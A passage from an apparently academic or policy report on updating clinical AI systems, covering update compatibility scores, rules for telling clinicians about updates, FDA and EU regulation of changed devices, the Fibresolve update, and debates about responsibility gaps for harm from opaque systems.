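The better model also helped these people less than its accuracy would suggest. They found 63% of the available matches with it and 56% with the old one, and they wrongly accepted matches about as often with both. Eight searches are too few for anyone to form habits that an update could disrupt, so the study provides little evidence about the harm in Bansal's game. But it does give reason to doubt that experienced staff will notice when a system has changed.

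### Counting the answers that an update breaks

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's correct answers with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new version is right on 930, but wrong on 45 that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
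|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The score is 855/900, or 0.95. The new version makes 30 fewer mistakes, but 45 of its 70 mistakes are in cases where users had learned to trust the system.

A score of 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds, because two accurate models cannot score much lower. The two versions make 170 errors between them, so both are right on at least 830 of the 1,000 cases and the score cannot fall below 0.92. If the new version's errors had fallen at random, the score would have been 0.93. A hospital should therefore ask for the number of newly wrong cases as well as the score.

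How much harm those 45 cases do depends on how well doctors knew the old version's faults. Suppose doctors correctly overrule the old version in a share *q* of the cases it gets wrong and accept its answer in all others. They then make 900 + 100*q* correct decisions. If they still look for errors only where they used to find them, they make 930 + 25*q* correct decisions after the update. The update therefore does immediate harm if *q* is above 0.4. Doctors who used to catch every error would fall from 1,000 correct decisions to 955, while doctors who accepted every answer would rise from 900 to 930.

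In the chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues, physicians were right only about a quarter of the time when the AI's advice was wrong. Physicians who catch so few errors would benefit from this update straight away. But those in the experiment were new to the system, and a physician who has worked with one for a year may catch many more.

The score also gives every error the same weight. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital and has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors are now among the elderly. The score would be close to 1, but the doctor would make mistakes with elderly patients because checking their predictions had seemed unnecessary.

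Standard training does not reliably produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 records, retrained them on 5,000 and compared the versions. A logistic regression that predicted deaths in hospital improved from an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. A neural network for the same task improved from 0.71 to 0.84, with a compatibility score of 0.76. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because few real updates increase the training data 25-fold.

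The developer's choice of threshold also affects the score. In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) give an example in which two models both rank every patient perfectly, yet their compatibility score can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the new model's threshold. For systems that staff use to compare patients' risks, they propose a measure that uses pairs of patients instead of a threshold. Each pair has one patient who had the outcome and one who did not. The measure is the share of pairs ranked correctly by the old version that the new version also ranks correctly. The original score still suits a sepsis alert, where staff care about whether a patient is above or below the threshold.

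### Doctors and guidelines also change

Hatherley considers the objection that all this applies a double standard, because doctors also change their practice without telling their colleagues, and many follow guidelines without knowing why committees revised them.

One reply is that unexplained changes do harm wherever they happen. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, advice on protective equipment changed often and for no clear reason, which left health workers confused and distrustful. Hatherley also argues that changes in software are more concerning than changes of mind in people, because a doctor can answer questions about the change, a small update can drastically alter a model's outputs, and one model may influence millions of decisions.

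These replies are not equally strong. A doctor's account of a change of mind may itself be a rationalisation, much like a post hoc explanation. Guidelines are a poor parallel for a different reason, since the committee usually publishes its reasoning and any doctor can read it. The argument from scale is the most convincing. When one doctor's opinion changes, a colleague may still hold the old one and object, but an update can change the answer on every ward overnight.

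Software is also easier to hold to a higher standard. A hospital that has kept the old version can run both versions on the same 1,000 records and list every patient whose result changed, which nobody can do with a doctor's judgement before and after a conference.

### Explanations, update cards and compatible training

Hatherley suggests developing explanations that compare two versions directly, as the table of Shapley values does. These explanations are still approximations, and they give busy doctors more to read. They also require someone to keep the old version running, which the seller of a tool built on a hosted language model may be unable to do.

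People may also judge such explanations by how plausible they sound. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) gave online workers AI advice on whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default. Halfway through, the researchers changed the explanations to varying degrees but kept the recommendations the same for everyone. Participants noticed the changes, but the study found no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the advice. In the loan task, where participants had some knowledge of their own, their stated trust and satisfaction shifted depending on whether the new explanations fitted their existing beliefs. A doctor might welcome an update because its reasons sound familiar, even if its answers are no better.

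If both versions of a readable model are weighted sums of the same inputs, a developer can subtract one set of weights from the other and show exactly how much each input contributed to the change in a patient's score. Hatherley concludes that readable models may often be the best choice until the other remedies improve. However, this comparison doesn't show whether the new weights are better, and for images there may be no readable model that is accurate enough.

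Developers could also issue an update card, a short document that lists what changed in a new version, such as its accuracy, training data, known limitations and the groups of patients for whom it now makes more mistakes. Cards take less work than the other remedies, but someone has to write one for every release, and Hatherley doubts that general information helps a doctor with a puzzling result for one patient. If a system changed every other day, developers would have to issue more cards than anyone could use.

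A vague card may be little better than none. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo identification website that a new model was available, without describing it, and let them switch between the two models for two weeks. Seven preferred the new one. Users' theories about how the models worked contradicted each other, and one user thought the old model was slower, although both took the same time. To prevent such guesswork in a hospital, a card would have to specify which patients' results had changed and in which direction.

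The remaining option is to train the new version to preserve the old one's correct answers. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = *L* + λ*D*

*L* is the ordinary loss, which measures the model's errors, and *D* is the same loss counted only for cases that the old version got right. An error on one of those cases therefore counts 1 + λ times as much as any other. As the developer raises λ, compatibility at first improves with little drop in accuracy, but the drop then grows.

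Ötles and colleagues tried a similar method for predicting deaths among 8,577 intensive care patients. In one setting, their ranking measure of compatibility rose from 0.947 to 0.966, while the AUROC fell by 0.009. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC change ran from a loss of 0.030 to a gain of 0.011, so improving compatibility may have noticeably reduced the AUROC. They did not test whether clinicians worked better with the more compatible model.

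Compatible training requires the developer to know which of the old answers were right. Hatherley points out that doctors have no universally accepted definition of sepsis, so the score for a sepsis alert depends on the definition the developer picks. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes tailoring updates to individual users, which can reduce the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy, but the benefit varied widely between users. In a hospital, tailored updates could also give two doctors on the same ward different answers for the same patient.

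### A rule for when to tell users

Staff will learn to ignore update announcements if their hospital makes one for every update, but without any announcements they will keep relying on outdated habits. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) propose a rule for choosing which updates to disclose.

1. **Profile.** Before the system goes into use, the provider lists the properties it must keep, such as accuracy, robustness to changes in the data and effective human oversight, with a way of measuring each. The measurements at time *t* form a list of numbers, *m*(*t*).
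2. **Levels.** The provider divides the possible measurements into a few levels of trustworthiness. In a toy example with accuracy alone, the boundaries are 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.95 to 0.91 leaves the system on the top level, but a fall to 0.89 moves it down. A change of level calls for action such as withdrawing the update or, where the EU AI Act requires it, a new assessment.
3. **Distance from the baseline.** If an update leaves the level unchanged, the provider calculates how far the measurements have moved since deployment at time *t*₀. The simplest distance, Δ, is the sum of the absolute differences between *m*(*t*) and *m*(*t*₀).
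4. **Threshold.** If Δ is greater than a chosen value ε, the provider tells users about the update.

Their hypothetical example is a system for emergency stroke care that combines brain scans with the patient's age, symptoms and time since onset. It recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist stroke centre, or monitoring them. After eight months, a software upgrade to the hospitals' scanners alters the images, and the provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its threshold. The AUROC improves slightly and the system stays on the top level. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and borderline cases switch more often between treatment and transfer.

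Whether the rule catches this depends on what the provider put in the profile. With invented figures:

| Measurement | At deployment | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| False-positive rate | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.05, the first two measurements give a distance of 0.02, so the update triggers no notice. Adding the third raises the distance to 0.10 and triggers one. Someone therefore has to suspect in advance that the update might affect elderly patients and include that measurement. The provider could rely less on such foresight by also measuring the share of test cases whose recommendation changed. This would also reveal an update that corrected 45 recommendations and made 45 others wrong while leaving every average the same.

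Measuring from deployment can also miss a large change. If one update moves the system far from its baseline and the next brings it back, the rule triggers no notice for the second update because the system is again close to the baseline, although staff have spent months getting used to the version in between. A provider could avoid this by measuring from the last version that users were told about.

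### The patient sent to be monitored

Four days after the update, a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) sends a patient for monitoring when the patient should have gone to the stroke centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the registrar knew the system had changed. Ferrario and Hatherley want to close this gap in the record, whoever is to blame, with a notice that the hospital acknowledges.

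One proposal is a banner on the triage screen warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. Tapping it would show which recommendations had changed and in which direction, while managers and auditors would get fuller records. This is much better than a document in a folder, which staff would not open during an emergency.

It is less clear that the banner would have saved this patient. The update made the system recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients, so a registrar who knew that might have found a recommendation to monitor more reassuring. To help, the banner would have had to identify the kind of borderline patient for whom the new version was more likely to miss a serious stroke, and the provider may not have known that four days after release.

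Ferrario and Hatherley say the threshold should be set and justified case by case, and they hold the provider responsible if it decides not to disclose. The provider has the test results for both versions, but it has a commercial reason to avoid notices that make its product look unstable. The hospital knows which changes would disrupt its work. It would be sensible for the two to agree on the profile and threshold before purchase, and for the hospital to see the measurements even when an update falls below the threshold.

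Nobody has published a test of the rule in a clinic, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave testing thresholds and notices to future work. Tapping the screen to acknowledge a notice is weak evidence that someone understood the change or remembered it later. A hospital could find out more by showing the notice to a random half of its staff and giving everyone practice cases in which the update had changed the recommendation, some for the better and some for the worse. The notice would be worth having if the staff who saw it rejected more of the new errors than the other staff did, without rejecting more of the corrections.

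## When an updated system still counts as the one that was approved

Regulators approve a device on evidence about one version, and the developer needs their permission to release an update. If regulators forbid later changes, the approved version goes out of date as patients, scanners and treatments change, but if they allow all changes, the approval soon refers to software that no hospital runs. Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen called this the update problem in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (2019). It hardly arises for drugs, because next year's tablets contain the same molecule as this year's.

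They advised regulators to put less effort into planning for future changes and more into monitoring devices in use. The FDA has so far relied mainly on approving plans, although its August 2026 discussion paper is somewhat closer to their position.

### What has to stay the same

On the strictest view, a system remains the same only while its parameters do. An engineer can check this by comparing two files, but every retrained model would count as a new system, even if it gave every patient the same result. A system with a new alert threshold would still count as the same one, because its parameters haven't changed. On the loosest view, a system stays the same as long as it keeps its name and purpose. Epic's two sepsis models would then count as one system, despite their very different designs.

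Ferrario and Hatherley find a middle position in the EU AI Act, which they read as implying a rule for when a system remains the same over time. The provider assesses a high-risk system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The system counts as the same one until an unplanned change affects its compliance with those requirements or alters its purpose. A new version could therefore be the same system in law even if every parameter had changed.

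The new version must meet the requirements and also come from the old one through changes that someone has checked. Meeting the requirements isn't enough, because a competitor's sepsis alert might meet them too. Even when each change is checked, small losses can add up. Suppose a developer may release any update whose sensitivity is at most 2 percentage points below the previous version's. Five updates could lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%, and each would pass. The developer can prevent this by comparing every version with the original or by setting a minimum sensitivity.

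Regulators need to know whether the evidence for the old version still supports the new one, and they can leave much of the philosophical puzzle unsolved. The original trial provides a good deal of evidence about the new version if both versions give the same answer for 990 of 1,000 test patients, but much less if they differ on 200. Approving changes in advance is a way of settling how much new testing each kind of change will need.

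### The American plan for approved changes

In the United States, a maker generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) provides an exception. The maker submits the plan with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, the maker can release the changes described in the plan without applying again. The agency explains what a plan should contain in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. The guidance is not binding. It recommends three parts, which might look like this for a sepsis alert:

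| Part of the plan | What the maker writes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which specific changes it intends to make | Retrain once a year on recent admissions, using the same inputs |
| Modification protocol | How it will manage data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance | Test on 5,000 admissions kept out of training, and release only if sensitivity is at least 80% and specificity at least 90% |
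| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how it will limit the risks | Extra false alerts could tire staff, so keep the old version ready to restore |

If the retrained model had a sensitivity of 78%, the maker could not release it under the plan. A model that also used nurses' notes as input would need a new application however well it performed, because the plan covers only the existing inputs.

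A plan protects patients only if its pass marks are set on the right measures. The AEGIS update described earlier sharply increased false alerts without changing the AUROC, so it would have passed a protocol that tested only that figure.

According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, under the current guidance makers should also state in the device's labelling that it has an authorised plan, and describe the changes they have made under that plan. Hospital staff who reread the labelling after buying a device can therefore find out that it may change.

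Few makers use these plans. Covington notes that the first ones date from 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a research letter in JAMA Health Forum by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who searched FDA databases for plans. They found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the agency authorised from 2023 to 2025.

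Of those 43 plans, 90% reported a list of changes, 83% a protocol for making them, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. The FDA expects every plan to include an impact assessment, so the plans may contain items that the public record omits. Of the plans that reported a way of notifying users, 70% relied on changes to labelling or instructions, 33% on notices in the software and 30% on writing to customers directly, with many using more than one method. Only about ten devices in the whole sample therefore had a publicly recorded plan to notify users on the screen they work with.

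Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity. They suspect unidentified barriers, since makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans. Some of the low use may be harmless, because a maker that doesn't intend to change its device doesn't need a plan, and many small changes need no application anyway. But some makers probably cannot describe future improvements in enough detail to get them approved in advance. Freyer and colleagues add that, in American experience, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

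### Fibresolve

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs that is hard to distinguish from more than 200 related conditions. When the scan is inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical lung biopsy, which can cause serious complications or death. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the maker, IMVARIA, updated the device under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the device. IMVARIA staff co-wrote the paper.

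Version 1 is a neural network that uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath). The system combines the two networks' outputs. If the extra measurements are missing, it uses version 1 instead.

Under the protocol, version 2 had to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and score no more than 10 percentage points below version 1 on either measure. The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that had supported the original authorisation.

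| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 83 patients with the disease | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Correct among 217 patients without it | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Correct in total | 222 | 228 |

The update passed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and for specificity from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. Both intervals are well within the 10-point margin, but both include zero, so they don't establish that version 2 is better. On the thin-slice scans the company intends the device for, version 2 detected one more patient out of 40 and raised two fewer false alarms among 97.

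The two versions gave the same answer for 290 of the 300 patients. The totals imply that eight of the ten changed answers were corrections and two were new errors. Version 2 was therefore right for 220 of the 222 patients version 1 got right, which gives a score of 0.99 on the compatibility measure from the last section. The update invalidated very little of what doctors might have learned about version 1.

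The fixed targets limit updates more than the 10-point margin suggests. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to show that sensitivity exceeds 30% in 83 patients, a version must detect at least 33 of them, one fewer than version 1 did. If IMVARIA keeps applying that target to the full group, successive updates cannot each lower sensitivity slightly.

The choice of patients is the weaker part of the test. Using the same 300 for both versions makes small differences visible, but their records date from 2005 to 2018. The results show that version 2 handles those scans about as well as version 1, but not whether either version suits the scanners and patients of 2026. If the company also tests versions 3, 4 and 5 on these patients, it will tend to favour designs that happen to suit them.

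Fibresolve remained legally the same device, although version 2 has a new architecture and uses patient information that version 1 never received. Version 1 is still used for some patients. In the test, it produced the results for the 29 of 300 patients who had no lung capacity on record. The update also did not improve the device's worst weakness, as both versions detected only 11.8% of patients with the disease whose lungs still worked fairly well.

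### Substantial modification in the European Union

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system already on the market or in use is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the requirements, even if the same hospital continues to use the system. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

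A sepsis alert whose provider had planned and documented yearly retraining would not need a new assessment each year. If unplanned retraining cut its sensitivity from 80% to 60%, it would clearly need one. Whether it would need one if unplanned retraining raised sensitivity to 85% is less clear, because the definition covers changes that affect compliance but does not specify whether an improvement counts.

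A substantial modification can also change who is legally responsible for the system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that an organisation that substantially modifies a system takes on the obligations of its provider. A hospital that bought a sepsis alert and retrained it in a way the maker had not planned could take on those obligations.

Most AI devices also come under the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own test of whether a change is "significant". The two laws overlap for devices that a notified body must check, usually those in Class IIa or above. Guidance from 2025 describes how a maker can cover both sets of requirements in one assessment, but Freyer and colleagues point out that the maker must still satisfy both.

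The AI Act's part of this arrangement does not yet apply to devices. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk requirements for devices to August 2028. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit those requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, and the Commission has until August 2, 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. For now, the Medical Device Regulation determines whether an update needs a new check.

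That regulation may change too. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding PCCPs to device law, and the proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026. Freyer and colleagues support the idea but note that it would cover only changes a maker can anticipate when applying. The Commission had also proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to devices. Parliament and the member states instead chose the narrower approach in the July regulation, although the idea could return.

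The reform would loosen the rules for devices that hospitals build themselves. A hospital could pass its own sepsis model to other institutions on grounds such as patient health, and could keep using it for ten years after an equivalent product came on the market. Freyer and colleagues warn that such systems might stay in routine use for long periods without a notified body ever examining them. The same would apply to every version the hospital produced.

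In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency named its work on adaptive AI Project Ship of Theseus, after the ancient puzzle about whether a ship remains the same once its owners have replaced every plank. In October 2023 the agency joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing guiding principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A plan should be focused, bounded, transparent and based on evidence, and it should take account of risk and cover the whole life of the product. The principles indicate what the three regulators expect of manufacturers, but they do not give anyone a legal right to release a change.

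### The FDA's paper on generative devices

A PCCP works best for a model that answers one question, with answers that can later be marked right or wrong. A generative device may receive almost any question and can answer it in many acceptable ways. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA considers the range of possible inputs and outputs too large to test. In its discussion paper of August 18, 2026, the agency therefore considers assessing these devices somewhat the way doctors are assessed.

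The FDA's discussion paper starts by rating a device's risk on two scales. One is how independently the device acts, which ranges from giving information, to directing someone to do something, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious it would be to rely on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a commentary by a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy carries little risk. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital is high risk, even though the device only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat without a doctor is rated less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

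A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not lower a device's rating. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA also recognises that a conversation may begin with general information and become more directive. A maker would have to consider errors that overstate urgency as well as those that understate it, since sending every patient to an emergency department also does harm.

Competency assessment would have two stages. In the first, benchmarking, the maker would run large numbers of standard tests to check whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its approved role, calculates doses correctly, gives consistent answers to a reworded question and works equally well for different groups of patients. The second, clinical confirmation, could use anything from old patient records to a prospective trial. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device runs on live cases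 without influencing care.

This proposal also suggests a new way to decide whether an updated device is still the approved one. After a change, the maker would repeat the original tests and compare the results with the first set. This is probably the only workable approach for a device built on an outside model, because the maker cannot inspect the model's parameters to see what changed.

Such an examination can miss important changes, though. Two versions may get the same score but make errors on different patients. A newer foundation model may also have been trained on a public benchmark's questions, which would raise its score without improving the device. The FDA lists such contamination among the known weaknesses of public benchmarks. Makers could guard against it with private test cases, but someone would have to keep writing new ones.

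The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty when it authorises a generative device, in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real outputs and watch for falling performance. Innolitics supports the exchange because a study before launch measures one version on one group of patients, while monitoring covers every later version and catches failures nobody predicted. It also acknowledges that the exchange would save companies money. The argument about versions is good and close to what Babic and colleagues recommended in 2019. But monitoring detects a fault only after the device has been used on patients, so the exchange is fair only if the regulator acts quickly on the findings.

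This may not happen soon. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes from experience as a device regulation consultant that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Lenz also thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers, and objects that the paper does not explain how a maker should set acceptance criteria for a device whose outputs vary. This last problem is more basic, because a PCCP or a repeated benchmark is of little use without a sensible pass mark.

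For outside models, the paper suggests the voluntary, confidential files mentioned in the first section. The FDA would like each file to describe the model's training data, its known failures in health care and the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. Notice would help device makers most, but Innolitics quotes the agency as conceding that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A company that sells a model to many industries may not do much extra work for its medical customers.

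### What the comments asked for

The paper received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The comments came from patients, care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*), and they give conflicting advice.

Groups representing care providers want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is true of tests before release, but less true of what happens on a particular ward, where the hospital holds the records.

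The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two axes as a guide to how much evidence a device needs, but not as a new classification system. The Chamber fears that a small difference in how a maker describes a product could bring much heavier requirements, leading companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also asks the FDA not to presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it, since gathering information for the next appointment is very different from telling a patient to change a dose today.

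The Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and would prefer tests of specific tasks. It disagrees with the FDA less than this suggests, because two of the tasks it proposes, gathering information from the patient and recognising when a case is urgent, are also on the FDA's list of benchmarks.

The disagreement about monitoring matters more. Healthcare Dive reported that in an earlier FDA consultation on how AI devices perform in use, device companies opposed universal monitoring requirements and wanted the agency to use its existing rules, while patients called for stronger reporting. If companies hold to that position, they have little to offer in exchange for a lighter review before sale.

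None of this has changed the rules. The FDA says the paper is not draft guidance, proposes no policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out its ideas. Covington says formal policy could take months or years, since the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance followed years later.

### What advance approval cannot cover

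A maker can plan only for changes it can foresee. The breast-screening company had no reason to expect that a minor update to the mammography equipment would triple its system's recalls. It could write a plan for that type of event, which would require testing the system on fresh images after any change to the scanner software and recalibrating it if necessary. But if the remedy is a new kind of model, the maker may have to apply for approval again, and in the meantime hospitals must either use a version they know is faulty or switch it off. Freyer and colleagues also mention systems that search databases such as PubMed, the index of medical research. These systems' answers can change whenever the database does, even if the device itself is not updated.

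Changes by an outside supplier are even harder to plan for, because the device maker does not decide what they are or when they happen. Khan and Saeed explain that Article 25 of the AI Act obliges suppliers of general-purpose models to give device makers the information they need to meet their own obligations. But if a supplier, perhaps one outside the EU, does not provide this information, the maker remains responsible for the whole device and may have no contractual way to get it. Khan and Saeed advise makers to require the information as a condition of purchase.

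The maker could not refuse the change even with full documentation. A useful PCCP for such a device might require the maker to run its tests on the supplier's new model before switching to it. That works only if the supplier announces the new model and keeps the old one available long enough for testing. Innolitics has proposed repeating a fixed set of tests every night to catch unannounced changes, but by the time the tests detect a change, the new model is already answering questions about patients.

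Approval in advance also provides less assurance when hospitals retrain their own copies, because the regulator approves a procedure for making models and each hospital has to carry it out properly. A hospital needs roughly 250 patients with sepsis to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points either way. If 10% of admissions have sepsis, each test requires about 2,500 admissions. A large hospital can manage this every year, but a small one may release models that it has hardly tested.

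An update may stay within its plan and still change how far doctors should rely on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that the AI Act's rules are meant to determine when a system needs a new assessment, and are too coarse to tell users what they need to know. Fibresolve's update passed every requirement, yet it changed a right answer to a wrong one for two of the 300 patients. In a clinic, a doctor who had come to trust the device for patients like those two would have no reason to look at them more carefully, unless the maker knew what they had in common and told its users.

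## Who is morally responsible for a decision made with an opaque system

People can mean four different things when they ask who is responsible for a harm. The family of the patient who died of sepsis, after a score of 0.14 triggered no alert, might be asking any of the four questions.

| Sense | What it means | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | A person's act or omission contributed to the harm | The developer trained the model, the hospital set the threshold and the doctor did not start antibiotics |
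| Role responsibility | A person's job includes a duty to prevent such harm | The developer has to test the model, the hospital has to supervise its use and the doctor has to assess the patient |
| Answerability | A person owes others the reasons for a decision | The family can ask the doctor why they waited and the hospital why it chose 0.2 |
| Blameworthiness | A person deserves blame for the harm | This depends on what each of them knew and controlled |

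Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give two conditions for blame that many philosophers accept and that go back to Aristotle. The person must have had control over the action, and must have understood it and its likely consequences well enough. Lack of control or understanding is no excuse if it results from the person's own recklessness or negligence. For example, a surgeon who operates drunk cannot use unsteady hands as an excuse, nor can a hospital claim ignorance of a risk described in a developer's safety notice that it never opened.

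### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine does harm, there may be nobody who meets these conditions. The argument can be put like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it.
2. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned. People can only test it and watch what it does.
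3. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour after its maker has handed it over.
4. Therefore, when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Opacity supports premise (2), about knowledge, and continual updating supports premise (3), about control. Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

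The argument rests on a plausible account of ordinary machines. If someone burns down their house with a candle that worked normally, it is their fault, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. The operating manual marks the boundary between the user's responsibility and the manufacturer's. It describes what the machine will do, which gives users control over the machine. If a machine changes its own behaviour, the manual soon stops describing it accurately.

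Matthias gives the example of a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies when no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias thinks that if the system diagnoses a healthy person with cancer, the programmer is not to blame, having done everything possible. An expert cannot check each result either, because the system is meant for places that have no expert.

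The premise about knowledge is too demanding, because blame rarely requires certainty about a particular case. Matthias dismisses statistics about a machine's performance because they do not guarantee that it will be right on a given occasion. A doctor who prescribes a drug that seriously harms one patient in 1,000 cannot know which patient it will be, yet deserves blame for giving it to someone with a mild cold. A developer who knows that its alert misses a fifth of sepsis cases likewise knows something relevant to whether it deserves blame. Testing can show how often an opaque system fails even when nobody can tell why. An untested update is worse in this respect, because nobody knows how often the new version fails.

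The premise about control fits continuously learning systems, which are hardly used in clinical care. With a locked system, somebody decides to release each new version. The developer still controls the system's behaviour, even though the doctor no longer does. If the tool runs on a hosted language model, the model's supplier has that control instead. But these people are far from the patient and may know little about how the ward uses the output.

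### Several gaps, or none

Matthias's argument is about a gap in blame, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes from three other gaps.

- **Culpability:** nobody is fairly to blame for a harm.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor cannot give a patient the reasons for a diagnosis.
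- **Public accountability:** a public body cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor made the important choices.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. A readable model would help the doctor explain the diagnosis, but it would not make an engineer care about more than the AUROC. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that long before AI, large organisations caused harms for which no one was clearly to blame, because many people contributed to each decision. They worry that if everyone has a good excuse, people will take less care and victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

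Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning: either we can trace a harm to human beings, who can then answer for it, or we cannot, in which case there is no suitable person to blame and it is a mistake to demand one. By allowing the second possibility, Tigard concedes most of what Matthias claimed. Both accept that nobody is to blame for some harms, but they disagree about whether that amounts to a gap.

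Tracing also poses a practical problem. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) asks how to ensure that measures against developers track the harm their networks actually caused, given how opaque the networks are. Tigard's *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* offers a partial answer by treating demands for reasons as a way of locating responsibility. For example, a patient's family can ask the developer what changed in the last release before they know who was at fault.

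In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) object that people constantly act with incomplete knowledge and control, and that we hold them responsible anyway. If any such limit were an excuse, people would be responsible for very little. They defend holding people responsible partly because being asked to answer for our actions makes us more responsible. This is a good reason to keep asking developers and hospitals for answers, but not to blame a nurse who could not have acted differently.

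Medicine also has long experience of harm for which no individual is to blame. Patients die from rare drug reactions that nobody could have foreseen, and hospitals investigate without looking for a culprit. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions. They would accept such failures if the technology lowers the overall risk, keeps the risk to each person as small as possible and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes we know what reasonable precautions are. We largely know this for bridges, but there is no agreed number of patients on whom a developer must test a retrained sepsis model.

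### Taking responsibility and sharing it

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system that is more accurate than the radiologist rates it benign with high confidence. The radiologist has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so they defer to it and do not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies.

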